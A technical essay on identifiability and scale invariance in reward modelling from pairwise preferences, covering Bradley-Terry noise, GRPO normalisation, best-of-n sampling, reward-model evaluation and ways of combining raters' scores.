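The paper deals with agents that act step by step. A sequence of steps is called a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the trajectory's return is the sum of those numbers, with later ones discounted. For a language model, we can treat the prompt as the starting point, the response as the trajectory and the score as the return. Theorems 3.8 to 3.12 cover five kinds of comparison. None of the five determines the rewards for steps that can never occur, so those are also left open.

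| Theorem | What the rater compares | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments of trajectories, with logistic errors | Nothing else |
| 3.9 | Whole trajectories, with logistic errors | A constant added to all returns |
| 3.10 | Fragments, without errors | At least a positive factor; at most any order-preserving change to the rewards that keeps zero at zero |
| 3.11 | Whole trajectories, without errors | At least a constant and a positive factor |
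| 3.12 | Lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly a constant and a positive factor |

Theorem 3.8 leaves so little about the reward undetermined because a fragment can be a single step or empty. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so comparing a step with an empty fragment reveals that step's reward, including its zero point. Raters of chatbot responses can't make such a comparison unless someone supplies a response whose value counts as zero.

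Theorem 3.9 is the closest to ordinary reward modelling. The freedom it describes, called potential shaping, is to add γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). The theorem requires Φ to have the same value at every starting state because the rater compares trajectories from all of them. Reward-model raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own value, which is the prompt-specific constant.

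The table shows that a rater who makes mistakes reveals more than one who does not. If a rater always chooses B over A, we learn only that she thinks B is better. If she chooses B 82% of the time and we know her noise is logistic, we also learn by how much. Her choice rates still give us her ranking, because she chooses the response she thinks is better more than half the time. With unlimited data, noisy choices therefore never reveal less than error-free ones.

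Skalse and colleagues concede that these results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on infinite data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of the gaps. For example, if a rater picks the wrong response 10% of the time however different the two responses are, her choices reveal only her ranking. The theorems also assume that the rater's sensitivity β is known. If it isn't, the scores can also be multiplied by any positive factor, and Theorem 3.9 leaves the same ambiguity as Theorem 3.12. With little data, the advantage of noise disappears. If B wins eight comparisons out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so even the order of A and B is uncertain.

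A rater's choices between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between her scores even if she never makes mistakes. Suppose rater 1 chooses between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives her B with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.25, then A lies a quarter of the way from C to B. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 2.0 for C, A and B fit this, and so do 10, 15 and 30, because the zero and unit of an interval scale are arbitrary.

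In the theorems, lottery choices and noisy choices both come from the same return, so they must agree. For real raters, they may not. A rater who dislikes risk might demand a 40% chance of B before accepting the gamble, which would put A at 0.4 of the way instead of 0.25. Even if her choices were coherent within each format, we could not tell from them which set of scores measures the strength of her preferences.

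### Requiring only the right order

The exact noise law is very hard to establish, so it is useful to know what can be done without it. Sun and colleagues propose that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means ranking any two responses in the same order as their true values. They assume that a rater picks the better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in true value grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this assumption, as do many others.

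On this view, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues also train ordinary classifiers, which take one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison, and they use the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. If each of rater 1's responses faced one of the other three at random, B would win 85% of the time, A 45%, D 39% and C 31%. The order is right, but the gap between B and A in log-odds is 1.9 instead of 1.5. If A and B faced only each other, the gap would be 3.0. The gaps between a classifier's scores therefore depend on the opponents each response faced as well as on the responses themselves.

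Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on two datasets, with six language models, as part of more than 12,000 experimental runs. Other reward models served as the raters, and the researchers measured how good a response each trained model selected from 500 candidates. The classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Selecting the best candidate requires only the right order, so the experiment is a suitable test of the theory.

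Training that weighs average scores needs more than the right order of responses. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that an order-preserving change to the scores does not affect the results of optimisation more generally. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons without errors are insufficient for finding the best behaviour when chance affects the outcome, because they reveal only an order. Suppose one version of a language model writes B and C equally often, while another always writes A. On rater 1's scores, the first version has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.5. If we lower B's score to 0.6, the ranking of the four responses stays the same, but the second version now has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.3.

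### Comparing responses to different prompts

We could also ask a rater whether one response answers its prompt better than another response answers a different prompt. If a response to the cooking question beats a response to the tax question 82% of the time, the first must score 1.5 higher, so we can't shift the scores on one prompt without shifting the scores on the other by the same amount. With enough of these comparisons to connect all the prompts, we could in principle choose only one constant for the whole reward model, instead of one for each prompt.

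Sun and colleagues recommend comparisons across prompts for a different reason. Two random responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so raters are likely to make mistakes when comparing them. In one of their calculations, the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the rater's sensitivity is β. The rater labels about 67% of pairs correctly when β·s is 1, and about 78% when it is 2. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value, so raters make fewer mistakes. Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions.

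In their experiments, 40,000 comparisons between responses to different prompts produced better reward models than 40,000 comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar, which they arranged by ranking ten responses and taking the middle two. When they took the best and the worst instead, comparing across prompts made much less difference.

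These results show that wider gaps produce better training data, but they do not show that people can compare an answer to a cooking question with an answer to a tax question on one scale. The simulated raters were reward models, which give every response a number. If they had been trained on comparisons within prompts, their comparisons across prompts would partly reflect arbitrary constants. The advice to seek wide gaps is also in tension with Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses that are close in value. Wide gaps make it easier to learn which response is better, but learning how much better it is is easier with moderate gaps.

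### Careless raters and weak preferences

In the calculation with β and s, a more careful rater and a wider spread of values have the same effect on the labels. The same ambiguity arises when we estimate how reliable several raters are, and our ability to resolve it depends on whether the raters share one set of scores.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all workers share the same scores r but differ in reliability. Worker s, with reliability β_s, prefers the first of two items with probability σ(β_s·(r₁ − r₂)). Reliability is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random, and −1 for an adversary who reverses the right answers.

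Under this assumption, choices determine the workers' relative reliability. For any pair of items, one worker's log-odds are β₁ times the score gap and another's are β₂ times the same gap, so dividing one by the other leaves β₁/β₂. The choices do not determine the overall unit, because multiplying all scores by c and dividing all reliabilities by c leaves every probability unchanged. Shejole and colleagues set the unit by convention. They centre the scores on zero, rescale them to a standard size after each round of fitting and adjust the reliabilities to compensate. Since reliabilities can be negative, c can also be −1, which turns honest workers into adversaries. Something other than the choices must rule this out, such as the assumption that most workers are honest.

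The method helps most when many workers are unreliable. Shejole and colleagues tested it on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two photographed people was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, it scored 69.59%, the plain model 68.04%, and an older method that also estimates reliability 70.02%. When the team added enough artificial spammers to the photograph task to make up 44.4% of its workers, the plain model did much worse, while their method stayed among the best.

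A shared set of scores is reasonable for age and reading difficulty, where the answers do not depend on the worker, but it may not be for preferences. If we had only rater 1's and rater 2's choices between A and B, the shared model would fit them perfectly, with rater 2's reliability at −1.13 times rater 1's. It would classify rater 2 as an adversary because she prefers A. Comparisons with the other responses show that this is a mistake, because a shared set of scores requires the ratio of the two raters' log-odds to be the same for every pair. Rater 2's log-odds are 13.5 times rater 1's for A over D, and −1.67 times for D over C.

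This check can rule out shared scores, but it cannot confirm them. Suppose a third rater's gaps are all exactly half of rater 1's, so that she chooses B over A 68% of the time. As with raters 1 and 2, we cannot tell from her choices whether she is half as careful as rater 1 or cares half as much about the differences. Her choices depend only on the product of sensitivity and value gap, and if each rater may have her own scores, we can divide that product between the two however we like.

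One way to assign each rater a sensitivity is to set the value of her worst response to 0 and her best to 1, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* does for its utilities. Each rater's sensitivity then equals the range of her scores, which is 2.0 for rater 1 and 2.7 for rater 2. But this makes rater 2 the more careful judge only if the difference in value between the best and worst responses is the same for both raters, and their choices provide no evidence that it is.

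Noise and strength can be confounded within a single rater too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who pay more attention to some pairs than to others and otherwise fall back on a default, such as picking the longer response. The log-odds for a pair are then attention × value gap + default. Without defaults, if attention can vary freely between pairs, it can be adjusted so that any values in the right order fit the choice rates. If defaults can also vary freely, any values will fit, even ones that rank A above B for rater 1, because a large enough default in favour of B would explain why she chooses B 82% of the time. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. We would need to limit the defaults in advance or observe them separately, for example by checking whether she still prefers B when both responses are the same length.

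## Statements about one reward model that survive rescaling

The table below applies the invariance test to eleven common statements about a single reward model, checking each against four kinds of change to a score r on prompt x. C(x) is a constant for each prompt, a is one positive number for all prompts, a(x) is a positive number for each prompt, and f is a strictly increasing function that may differ between prompts. "Yes" means that no change of that kind can alter whether the statement is true. P and Q are policies, the usual name for language models in reinforcement learning.

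| Statement | r + C(x) | a·r + C(x) | a(x)·r + C(x) | f(r) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B scores above A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four changes keep the order |
| B scores 1.5 more than A | Yes | No | No | No | A new unit resizes the gap |
| B's lead over A exceeds A's lead over C, on one prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A new unit resizes both gaps alike, but f need not |
| The gap between two cooking answers exceeds the gap between two tax answers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Both prompts need the same unit |
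| A scores twice as high as B | No | No | No | No | The ratio depends on the zero point |
| The cooking answers are better than the tax answers | No | No | No | No | Each prompt has its own constant |
| P has a higher mean score than Q on the same prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Constants cancel, but separate units reweight the prompts |
| The mean score rose by 20% | No | No | No | No | The percentage depends on the zero point |
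| This response scores above 1, so we accept it | No | No | No | No | A constant can move any response across the line |
| P's response outscores Q's on 60% of prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the order on each prompt counts |
| The reward model orders 75% of pairs as the raters did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the order within each pair counts |

Which column applies depends on the evidence. For Bradley-Terry scores in noise units, only the constants are free. If the scores are meant to express how much raters value the responses, the unit is free too. In that case, each prompt has its own unit if the raters were more careful on some prompts than others, perhaps because they know more about cooking than about tax. If we trust only the rankings, the last column applies.

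A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, so "this response scores above 1" is either true or false for that model. But retraining could shift the constants without changing any predicted comparison. A threshold tuned on one reward model may therefore work well for that model on similar prompts, but there is no reason to expect it to work for the next one. A safer rule is to accept a response if it scores at least 1 above a reference response to the same prompt, because the constant cancels when the scores are subtracted. If scores are in noise units, this rule accepts responses that would beat the reference at least 73% of the time.

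### Means, percentages and win rates

Suppose P and Q each answer one cooking question and one tax question.

| | P: cooking, tax | P's mean | Q: cooking, tax | Q's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0, 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.5, 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Add 10 to cooking, subtract 3 from tax | 12.0, −2.7 | 4.65 | 10.5, −1.7 | 4.40 |
| Double all scores | 4.0, 0.6 | 2.30 | 1.0, 2.6 | 1.80 |
| Double the tax scores only | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.5, 2.6 | 1.55 |

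P's lead of 0.25 is the average of its lead on cooking, 1.5, and its lead on tax, −1.0. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt changes neither lead. Doubling all scores doubles the average lead, but doubling only the tax scores gives more weight to the question Q answers better, which puts Q ahead. So when each prompt has its own unit, we can safely compare the means only if one policy does at least as well as the other on every prompt.

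The constants cancel only if both policies answer the same prompts equally often. A training curve often plots the mean score on a new batch of prompts at each step, so it moves partly because the prompts' constants differ between batches. Large random batches average out most of this movement. Averaging doesn't remove the constants when we compare the mean score on coding prompts with that on poetry prompts.

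Even on the same prompts, the percentage change in the mean score depends on what constant we add to every score. If the mean rises from 5.0 to 6.0, it rises by 20%. If we add 10 to every score, the mean rises from 15.0 to 16.0, or by 6.7%. If we subtract 5 instead, it rises from 0 to 1.0, and the percentage is undefined. The developer can still report that the mean rose by 1.0 noise units.

We can't tell from a rise of 1.0 how often the new policy gives the better response. Suppose it scores 3 higher than the old one on one prompt and 1 lower on another. The mean rise is 1.0, but the new policy scores higher on only half of the prompts. Some people instead average the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, here 95% and 27%, to get a win rate of 61%. This win rate depends on the unit, since doubling the scores lowers it to 56%. Only the win rate based on which response scores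 higher has a "yes" in every column.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs only the order of the scores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give a formula for the result. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and let q(x, y) be the share of the policy's responses to x that y outscores. If ties are negligible, best-of-n sampling returns y with probability

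n · π(y|x) · q(x, y)^(n−1).

For best-of-n sampling to return y, one of the n draws has to be y and the other n − 1 all have to score lower. With n = 16, a response that outscores 90% of the others becomes 3.3 times as likely as in a single draw, while a response in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The scores affect these probabilities only through q, the fraction of responses that y outscores, which depends only on the order of the scores.

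### Training with a penalty for divergence

Reinforcement learning usually works with average scores. The standard objective is the policy's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. The penalty is a weight γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy π writes. The policy that maximises this objective is

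π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/γ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/γ), so this factor cancels. Multiplying all scores by a has the same effect as dividing γ by a. If rater 1 became half as sensitive, her scores would halve, which would affect the policy the same way as doubling the penalty γ.

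The table shows the best policy for several versions of rater 1's scores, assuming that the starting policy produces her four responses equally often and that γ is 1. Percentages are rounded.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2.0, 0, 0.3 | 14% | 65% | 9% | 12% |
| 10.5, 12.0, 10, 10.3 | 14% | 65% | 9% | 12% |
| 1.0, 4.0, 0, 0.6 | 5% | 91% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0, 0.3 | 28% | 31% | 17% | 23% |

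Setting γ to 2 undoes the doubling in the third row, but no value of γ undoes the change in the last row, which moves only B and keeps the order the same. Making B 4.48 times as likely as A again would require lowering γ to 0.067, and A would then be about 1,800 times as likely as C instead of 1.65 times. In general, adjusting γ can restore the old policy only if every gap between scores has changed by the same factor, which means the new scores must be an affine function of the old ones.

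In the first row, the trained policy produces B 4.48 times as often as A, which matches the odds that rater 1 chooses B over A. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the optimum as a weighted geometric average of the starting policy and the distribution from Luce's choice rule, which gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. With γ = 1 and a starting policy that gives every response the same probability, the trained policy reproduces Luce's probabilities.

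### Very good responses and slightly better ones

A policy should not necessarily copy the raters' odds. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their scores are 4.60 and 6.91 above the reference, a gap of 2.31. With γ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the policy's odds of the better response over the other by e^2.31, or about 10. Yet if the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses.

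Wang and colleagues propose training on a transformed score instead:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

The quantity u is the logarithm of the probability that y beats the reference. For the two responses, u is log 0.99 and log 0.999, so the probability differs by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. u rises almost as fast as r for responses far below the reference and barely rises for responses far above it, so training concentrates on improving bad responses.

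Wang and colleagues call a response good if it beats the reference. Their formula follows from wanting the trained policy to write what the starting policy would write if we kept only the good responses. This means multiplying each response's starting probability by its probability of being good. In the formula for the optimum, the multiplier is exp(u) when γ = 1, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

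Wang and colleagues point out that a nonlinear transformation of raw scores would be sensitive to C(x), and that subtracting the reference's score removes this sensitivity. The transformation still needs the noise unit, because the probability of beating the reference depends on it. The transformation also depends heavily on which response is the reference. If the weaker of the two responses were the reference, it would beat an equally good response 50% of the time and the stronger one would beat it 91% of the time, so the factor would be 1.8 instead of 1.01.

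For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they estimated the score that 85% of the starting policy's responses fall below, using 64 samples per prompt. In their experiments on each quality separately, the transformed scores gave better win rates than raw scores for the same divergence from the starting policy. Other language models judged the wins. The result supports the transformation as a training method, but the comparisons themselves don't favour it over raw scores. (Transformed scores also have a natural interpretation when we add them across criteria, which matters for combining reward models.)

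### Scores relative to a group

Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO, is the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm turns their scores into advantages:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If rater 1's four responses form the group, the numbers are as follows.

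| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score minus the mean, 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, 0.77 | −0.26 | 1.69 | −0.91 | −0.52 |
| The same calculation with B's score at 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.09 | −1.53 | −0.22 |

Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit. Advantages computed with both steps therefore stay the same under a separate affine change to each prompt's scores. Without the division, they stay the same only if the change adds a constant to each prompt's scores. Both kinds of advantage can change even when the order of the scores doesn't. For example, lowering B's score from 2.0 to 0.6 keeps the ranking the same but moves A from below the group's mean to above it, so training would make A more likely instead of less likely.

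Groups of two are an exception. Each score is half the gap between the two scores away from their mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always 1 and −1. Vojnovic and Yun note that training then depends only on which response scored higher. For very large groups, they find that the reward part of the objective becomes the new policy's mean score minus the previous policy's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the previous policy's scores.

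The division has a cost if the units are comparable across prompts. Two responses scored 0 and 0.01 get the same advantages as two responses scored 0 and 10, so a near-tie influences training as much as a clear win. Vojnovic and Yun show that leaving out the division makes the reward part of the objective match that of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. GRPO's penalty would still differ, because it behaves like a Kullback-Leibler divergence with the two policies swapped. The exponential formula for the optimum therefore applies only if we change both parts. (Developers also standardise scores when they add several reward models together, which raises further problems.)

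### Replacing scores with ranks

Balashankar and colleagues go further and keep only the order of the scores for training. They replace each response's score with its calibrated reward, the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, counting ties as half. They prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the calibrated reward unchanged. They chose this approach partly because they had scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, plotted scores against ranks, and found that the relationship varied from prompt to prompt.

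If the starting policy writes rater 1's four responses equally often, their calibrated rewards are 0.875 for B, 0.625 for A, 0.375 for D and 0.125 for C. B's lead of 1.5 over A and A's lead of 0.2 over D both become 0.25. If the policy instead writes C 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the values become 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.35. The new gaps are well defined, but they measure how often the starting policy writes something in between, not how strongly the rater prefers one response to another.

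In practice, the team estimated the calibrated reward from 100 responses per prompt. With that many responses, their error bound guarantees that, with 95% probability, every estimate for a given prompt is within 0.14 of its true value.

Training on calibrated rewards with the usual penalty maximises the win rate against the starting policy minus that penalty. Training on the logarithm of the calibrated reward q, with penalty weight γ = 1/(n − 1), gives exactly the best-of-n distribution, because exp((n − 1)·log q) equals q^(n−1). In the team's experiments, calibrated rewards gave better win rates than competing methods for the same divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar ones on summarisation. When the team also adapted the rewards to best-of-4 sampling, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation.

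These results are good evidence that training can work with order alone. However, a win rate also depends only on order, so the evaluation could not detect a loss in average quality. Suppose again that one policy writes B and C equally often while another always writes A. Each wins half the time, although the first has the higher average on rater 1's scores. That difference matters if we care about the size of improvements and not only how often they happen.

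### Does accuracy predict how well training goes?

If only the order of a reward model's scores mattered, its pairwise accuracy should predict the quality of the policies trained with it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the "golden" model, standing in for human judgement, and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the golden model, and what share of the possible improvement in the golden score a policy achieved when optimised for the substitute.

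Accuracy predicted this share fairly well for best-of-n sampling, with a rank correlation of 0.753, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.610 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues also calculate what accuracy implies when the substitute's score equals the golden score plus independent noise, with the golden score and the noise both normally distributed. In that case, accuracy determines how much of an apparent improvement is real. At 75% accuracy, the noise varies as much as the golden score does, so half of the improvement is real. The reward models didn't follow this pattern closely. For some, stronger selection eventually lowered the golden score, while others with similar accuracy showed almost no decline.

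*RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark, includes a larger test of the difference between selection and training. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. But in the PPO experiments, which used 17 reward models, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

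More recent results support the same conclusion. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 for reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. The accuracy of these models ranged only from 73% to 76% on one benchmark, which would weaken any correlation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) finds that a higher score on the original RewardBench doesn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept response lengths much more stable.

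Accuracy may correlate weakly with results because a benchmark tests the wrong pairs, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that score gaps matter. For example, a reward model that favours long responses gets the order wrong on responses that the policy learns to write during training, and a fixed benchmark may contain few of those. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) supports this explanation, since it claims that its test pairs predict results from best-of-n sampling and PPO much better than other benchmarks do. Wen and colleagues' results also give some support to the view that only order matters. With five responses per prompt, a measure that used the golden scores predicted results about as well as one that used only their ranks. The correlations were 0.663 and 0.664 for best-of-n sampling, and 0.685 and 0.680 for PPO.

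### The same order with different gaps

A better test keeps the order of the scores fixed and changes only the gaps between them, as an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper focuses on reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. If the policy writes rater 1's four responses equally often, the variance is 0.595. Changing B's score to 0.6 lowers the variance to 0.053 without changing the order.

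Low variance in the scores slows training because the policy improves by shifting probability from low-scoring to high-scoring responses. When the scores are nearly equal, the objective is almost flat, so its gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the average score by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. This bound holds no matter how accurate the reward model is.

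Variance also depends on the unit, since doubling the scores quadruples it, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. They used one large reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, and trained five others on preferences it labelled. They made one more by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which moved responses closer together but kept their order. Its accuracy was therefore perfect, but its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.256 for ArmoRM and 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. They then used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

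The perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the ground-truth score significantly more slowly than less accurate models. The table lists the correlations between the reward models' properties and the improvement in the ground-truth score after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 |
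| Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy on responses from the original dataset | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.828 |

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were few reward models and the experimenters had designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse. In a separate experiment with four publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores most, but the ground-truth score didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

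The size of the gaps between scores affects which responses training favours, as well as how fast training proceeds. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy in which each response has its own adjustable weight. A response's weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. Suppose the policy writes C 60% of the time, A 39% and B only 1%. On rater 1's scores, the average is 0.215, and A's weight grows about six times as fast as B's because A is far more common. The policy first moves towards A, which is mediocre, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near such a response for arbitrarily long.

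If we lower A's score from 0.5 to 0.01, the order is still B, A, C, but A is now below the policy's average of 0.024, so A's weight shrinks and B's grows. A less faithful score for A can therefore lead the policy to the best response sooner.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve accuracy as a measure of reward models. Their version doesn't count a ranking error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour them. The average depends on the gaps between scores, so this version measures more than their order. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy they tried had a correlation above 0.4 with those results, and some correlations were negative. They suggest this is because rankings contain only coarse information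 and because benchmarks don't cover the relevant prompts and responses.

For questions with several correct answers, *RewardBench 2* already tests whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best and worst correct answers. This compares two gaps on the same prompt, so the result stays the same even if each prompt has its own unit and constant.

Sun and colleagues' view that only order matters therefore fails in practice as well as in theory for reinforcement learning on average scores. But the experiments don't show that training works best with the score gaps inferred from raters' choices. Razin and colleagues found that, in the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a less accurate reward model could raise the ground-truth score faster than training on the ground truth itself. So a developer may have good reason to change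 the gaps, as long as nobody then reads the new ones as measurements of how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

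## Which ways of combining raters survive rescaling

A rule for combining raters turns their scores for a response into one score. For example, if two raters give response A 0.5 and 2.7 and response B 2.0 and 1.0, the sums are 3.2 and 3.0, so A wins. For this comparison to be meaningful, the same response must win whichever admissible scale we choose for each rater. Few rules meet this condition, and which ones do depends on which changes to the raters' scores are admissible.

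### Independent scales and common scales

Raters have independent scales if we may transform each rater's scores separately, and a common scale if we must transform all their scores in the same way.

Suppose the combined score is the higher of the two raters' scores, which is 2.7 for A and 2.0 for B. If we add 3 to both raters' scores, the maximums become 5.7 and 5.0, and A still wins. If we add 3 to only rater 1's scores, the maximums become 3.5 and 5.0, and B wins. When zero points are arbitrary, comparing maximums is therefore meaningful only if the raters share a scale, so that any shift applies to both.

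Reward models trained separately on each rater's choices have independent scales, because no choice involves more than one rater. Putting two raters on a common scale requires information that relates their scales, such as a questionnaire in which both use "poor", "fair" and "good" in the same sense. Giving them the same words is not enough, because one rater may call "good" what the other calls "fair".

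### The rules that survive

Two surveys cover most of the mathematics. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) is about people's welfare, and *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) is about measurements in general. In the table, s is a score from rater i. A subscript i means the change may differ between raters.

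| Raters' scales | Allowed change | Rules that survive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent difference | s + bᵢ | Weighted sums | Monotonicity, continuity |
| Independent ratio, positive scores | aᵢ·s | Weighted products | Monotonicity, continuity |
| Independent ratio, scores of either sign | aᵢ·s | One rater's score | Monotonicity, continuity |
| Independent interval | aᵢ·s + bᵢ | One rater's score | Monotonicity, continuity |
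| Independent ordinal | fᵢ(s) | One rater's score | Monotonicity |
| Common ordinal | f(s) | Minimum, maximum, median and other functions built from minima and maxima | Monotonicity |

Monotonicity means that raising one rater's score never lowers the combined score, and raising every rater's score raises it. Continuity means that if one response ranks above another, a small enough change in the scores does not change that. Any strictly increasing function of a surviving rule also survives, because it ranks responses identically. For example, the mean survives whenever the sum does.

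All six results also assume that the rule works for every possible combination of scores and that it compares two responses using only their own scores. The scores of C and D therefore cannot affect whether A beats B.

### Why a free zero point forces a weighted sum

Suppose each rater's zero point is arbitrary but her unit is fixed, as with Bradley-Terry scores in noise units. We can then subtract 2.0 from all of rater 1's scores and 1.0 from all of rater 2's. Response B now scores 0 with both raters, while response A scores −1.5 with rater 1 and 1.7 with rater 2. This shift must not change which response wins, so the result can depend only on A's score minus B's for each rater, which is −1.5 for rater 1 and 1.7 for rater 2.

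Suppose that two responses tie when one scores 1 lower than the other with rater 1 and t higher with rater 2. If response Y differs from response X in this way, and response Z differs from Y in the same way, then X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, so X ties with Z. Z scores 2 lower than X with rater 1 and 2t higher with rater 2, so a gain of 2t with rater 2 balances a loss of 2 with rater 1.

By the same reasoning, a gain of t/2 balances a loss of 1/2, because two such steps must add up to the original tie. Continuity extends this to losses of every size. The exchange rate between the two raters is therefore constant, and the rule ranks responses by

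t · (rater 1's score) + (rater 2's score).

If no gain for rater 2 can balance a loss for rater 1, then rater 1 decides alone, which is a weighted sum where rater 2 has a weight of 0. D’Aspremont and Gevers prove the result for any number of raters by showing geometrically that a flat boundary separates the leads with which a response wins from those with which it loses.

The theorem doesn't determine t, but if we also require that swapping the two raters' scores for a response changes nothing, t must be 1. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a short proof, which they credit to the mathematician John Milnor. We can compare A, with scores of 0.5 and 2.7, to a response E with scores of 2.0 and 1.2, which has the same sum.

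1. Exchange E's scores, so that they become 1.2 and 2.0.
2. Subtract 0.5 from both responses' scores with rater 1, and 2.0 from both responses' scores with rater 2. A now has 0 and 0.7, and E has 0.7 and 0.
3. Exchange E's scores again. Both responses now have 0 and 0.7, so they must tie.

Exchanging scores makes sense only if one unit means the same for both raters. d'Aspremont and Gevers remark that when only the zero points can be chosen freely, it is natural to interpret the unit as comparable between people. But this interpretation does not follow from the fact that each rater's scores form a difference scale.

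### Why a free unit leaves one rater

The table shows what happens to the sums for A and B when we change the raters' scores.

| Change | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 2.7 = 3.2 | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | A |
| Add 10 to rater 1, subtract 3 from rater 2 | 10.5 − 0.3 = 10.2 | 12.0 − 2.0 = 10.0 | A |
| Double both raters' scores | 1.0 + 5.4 = 6.4 | 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.0 | A |
| Double rater 1's scores only | 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.7 | 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 | B |

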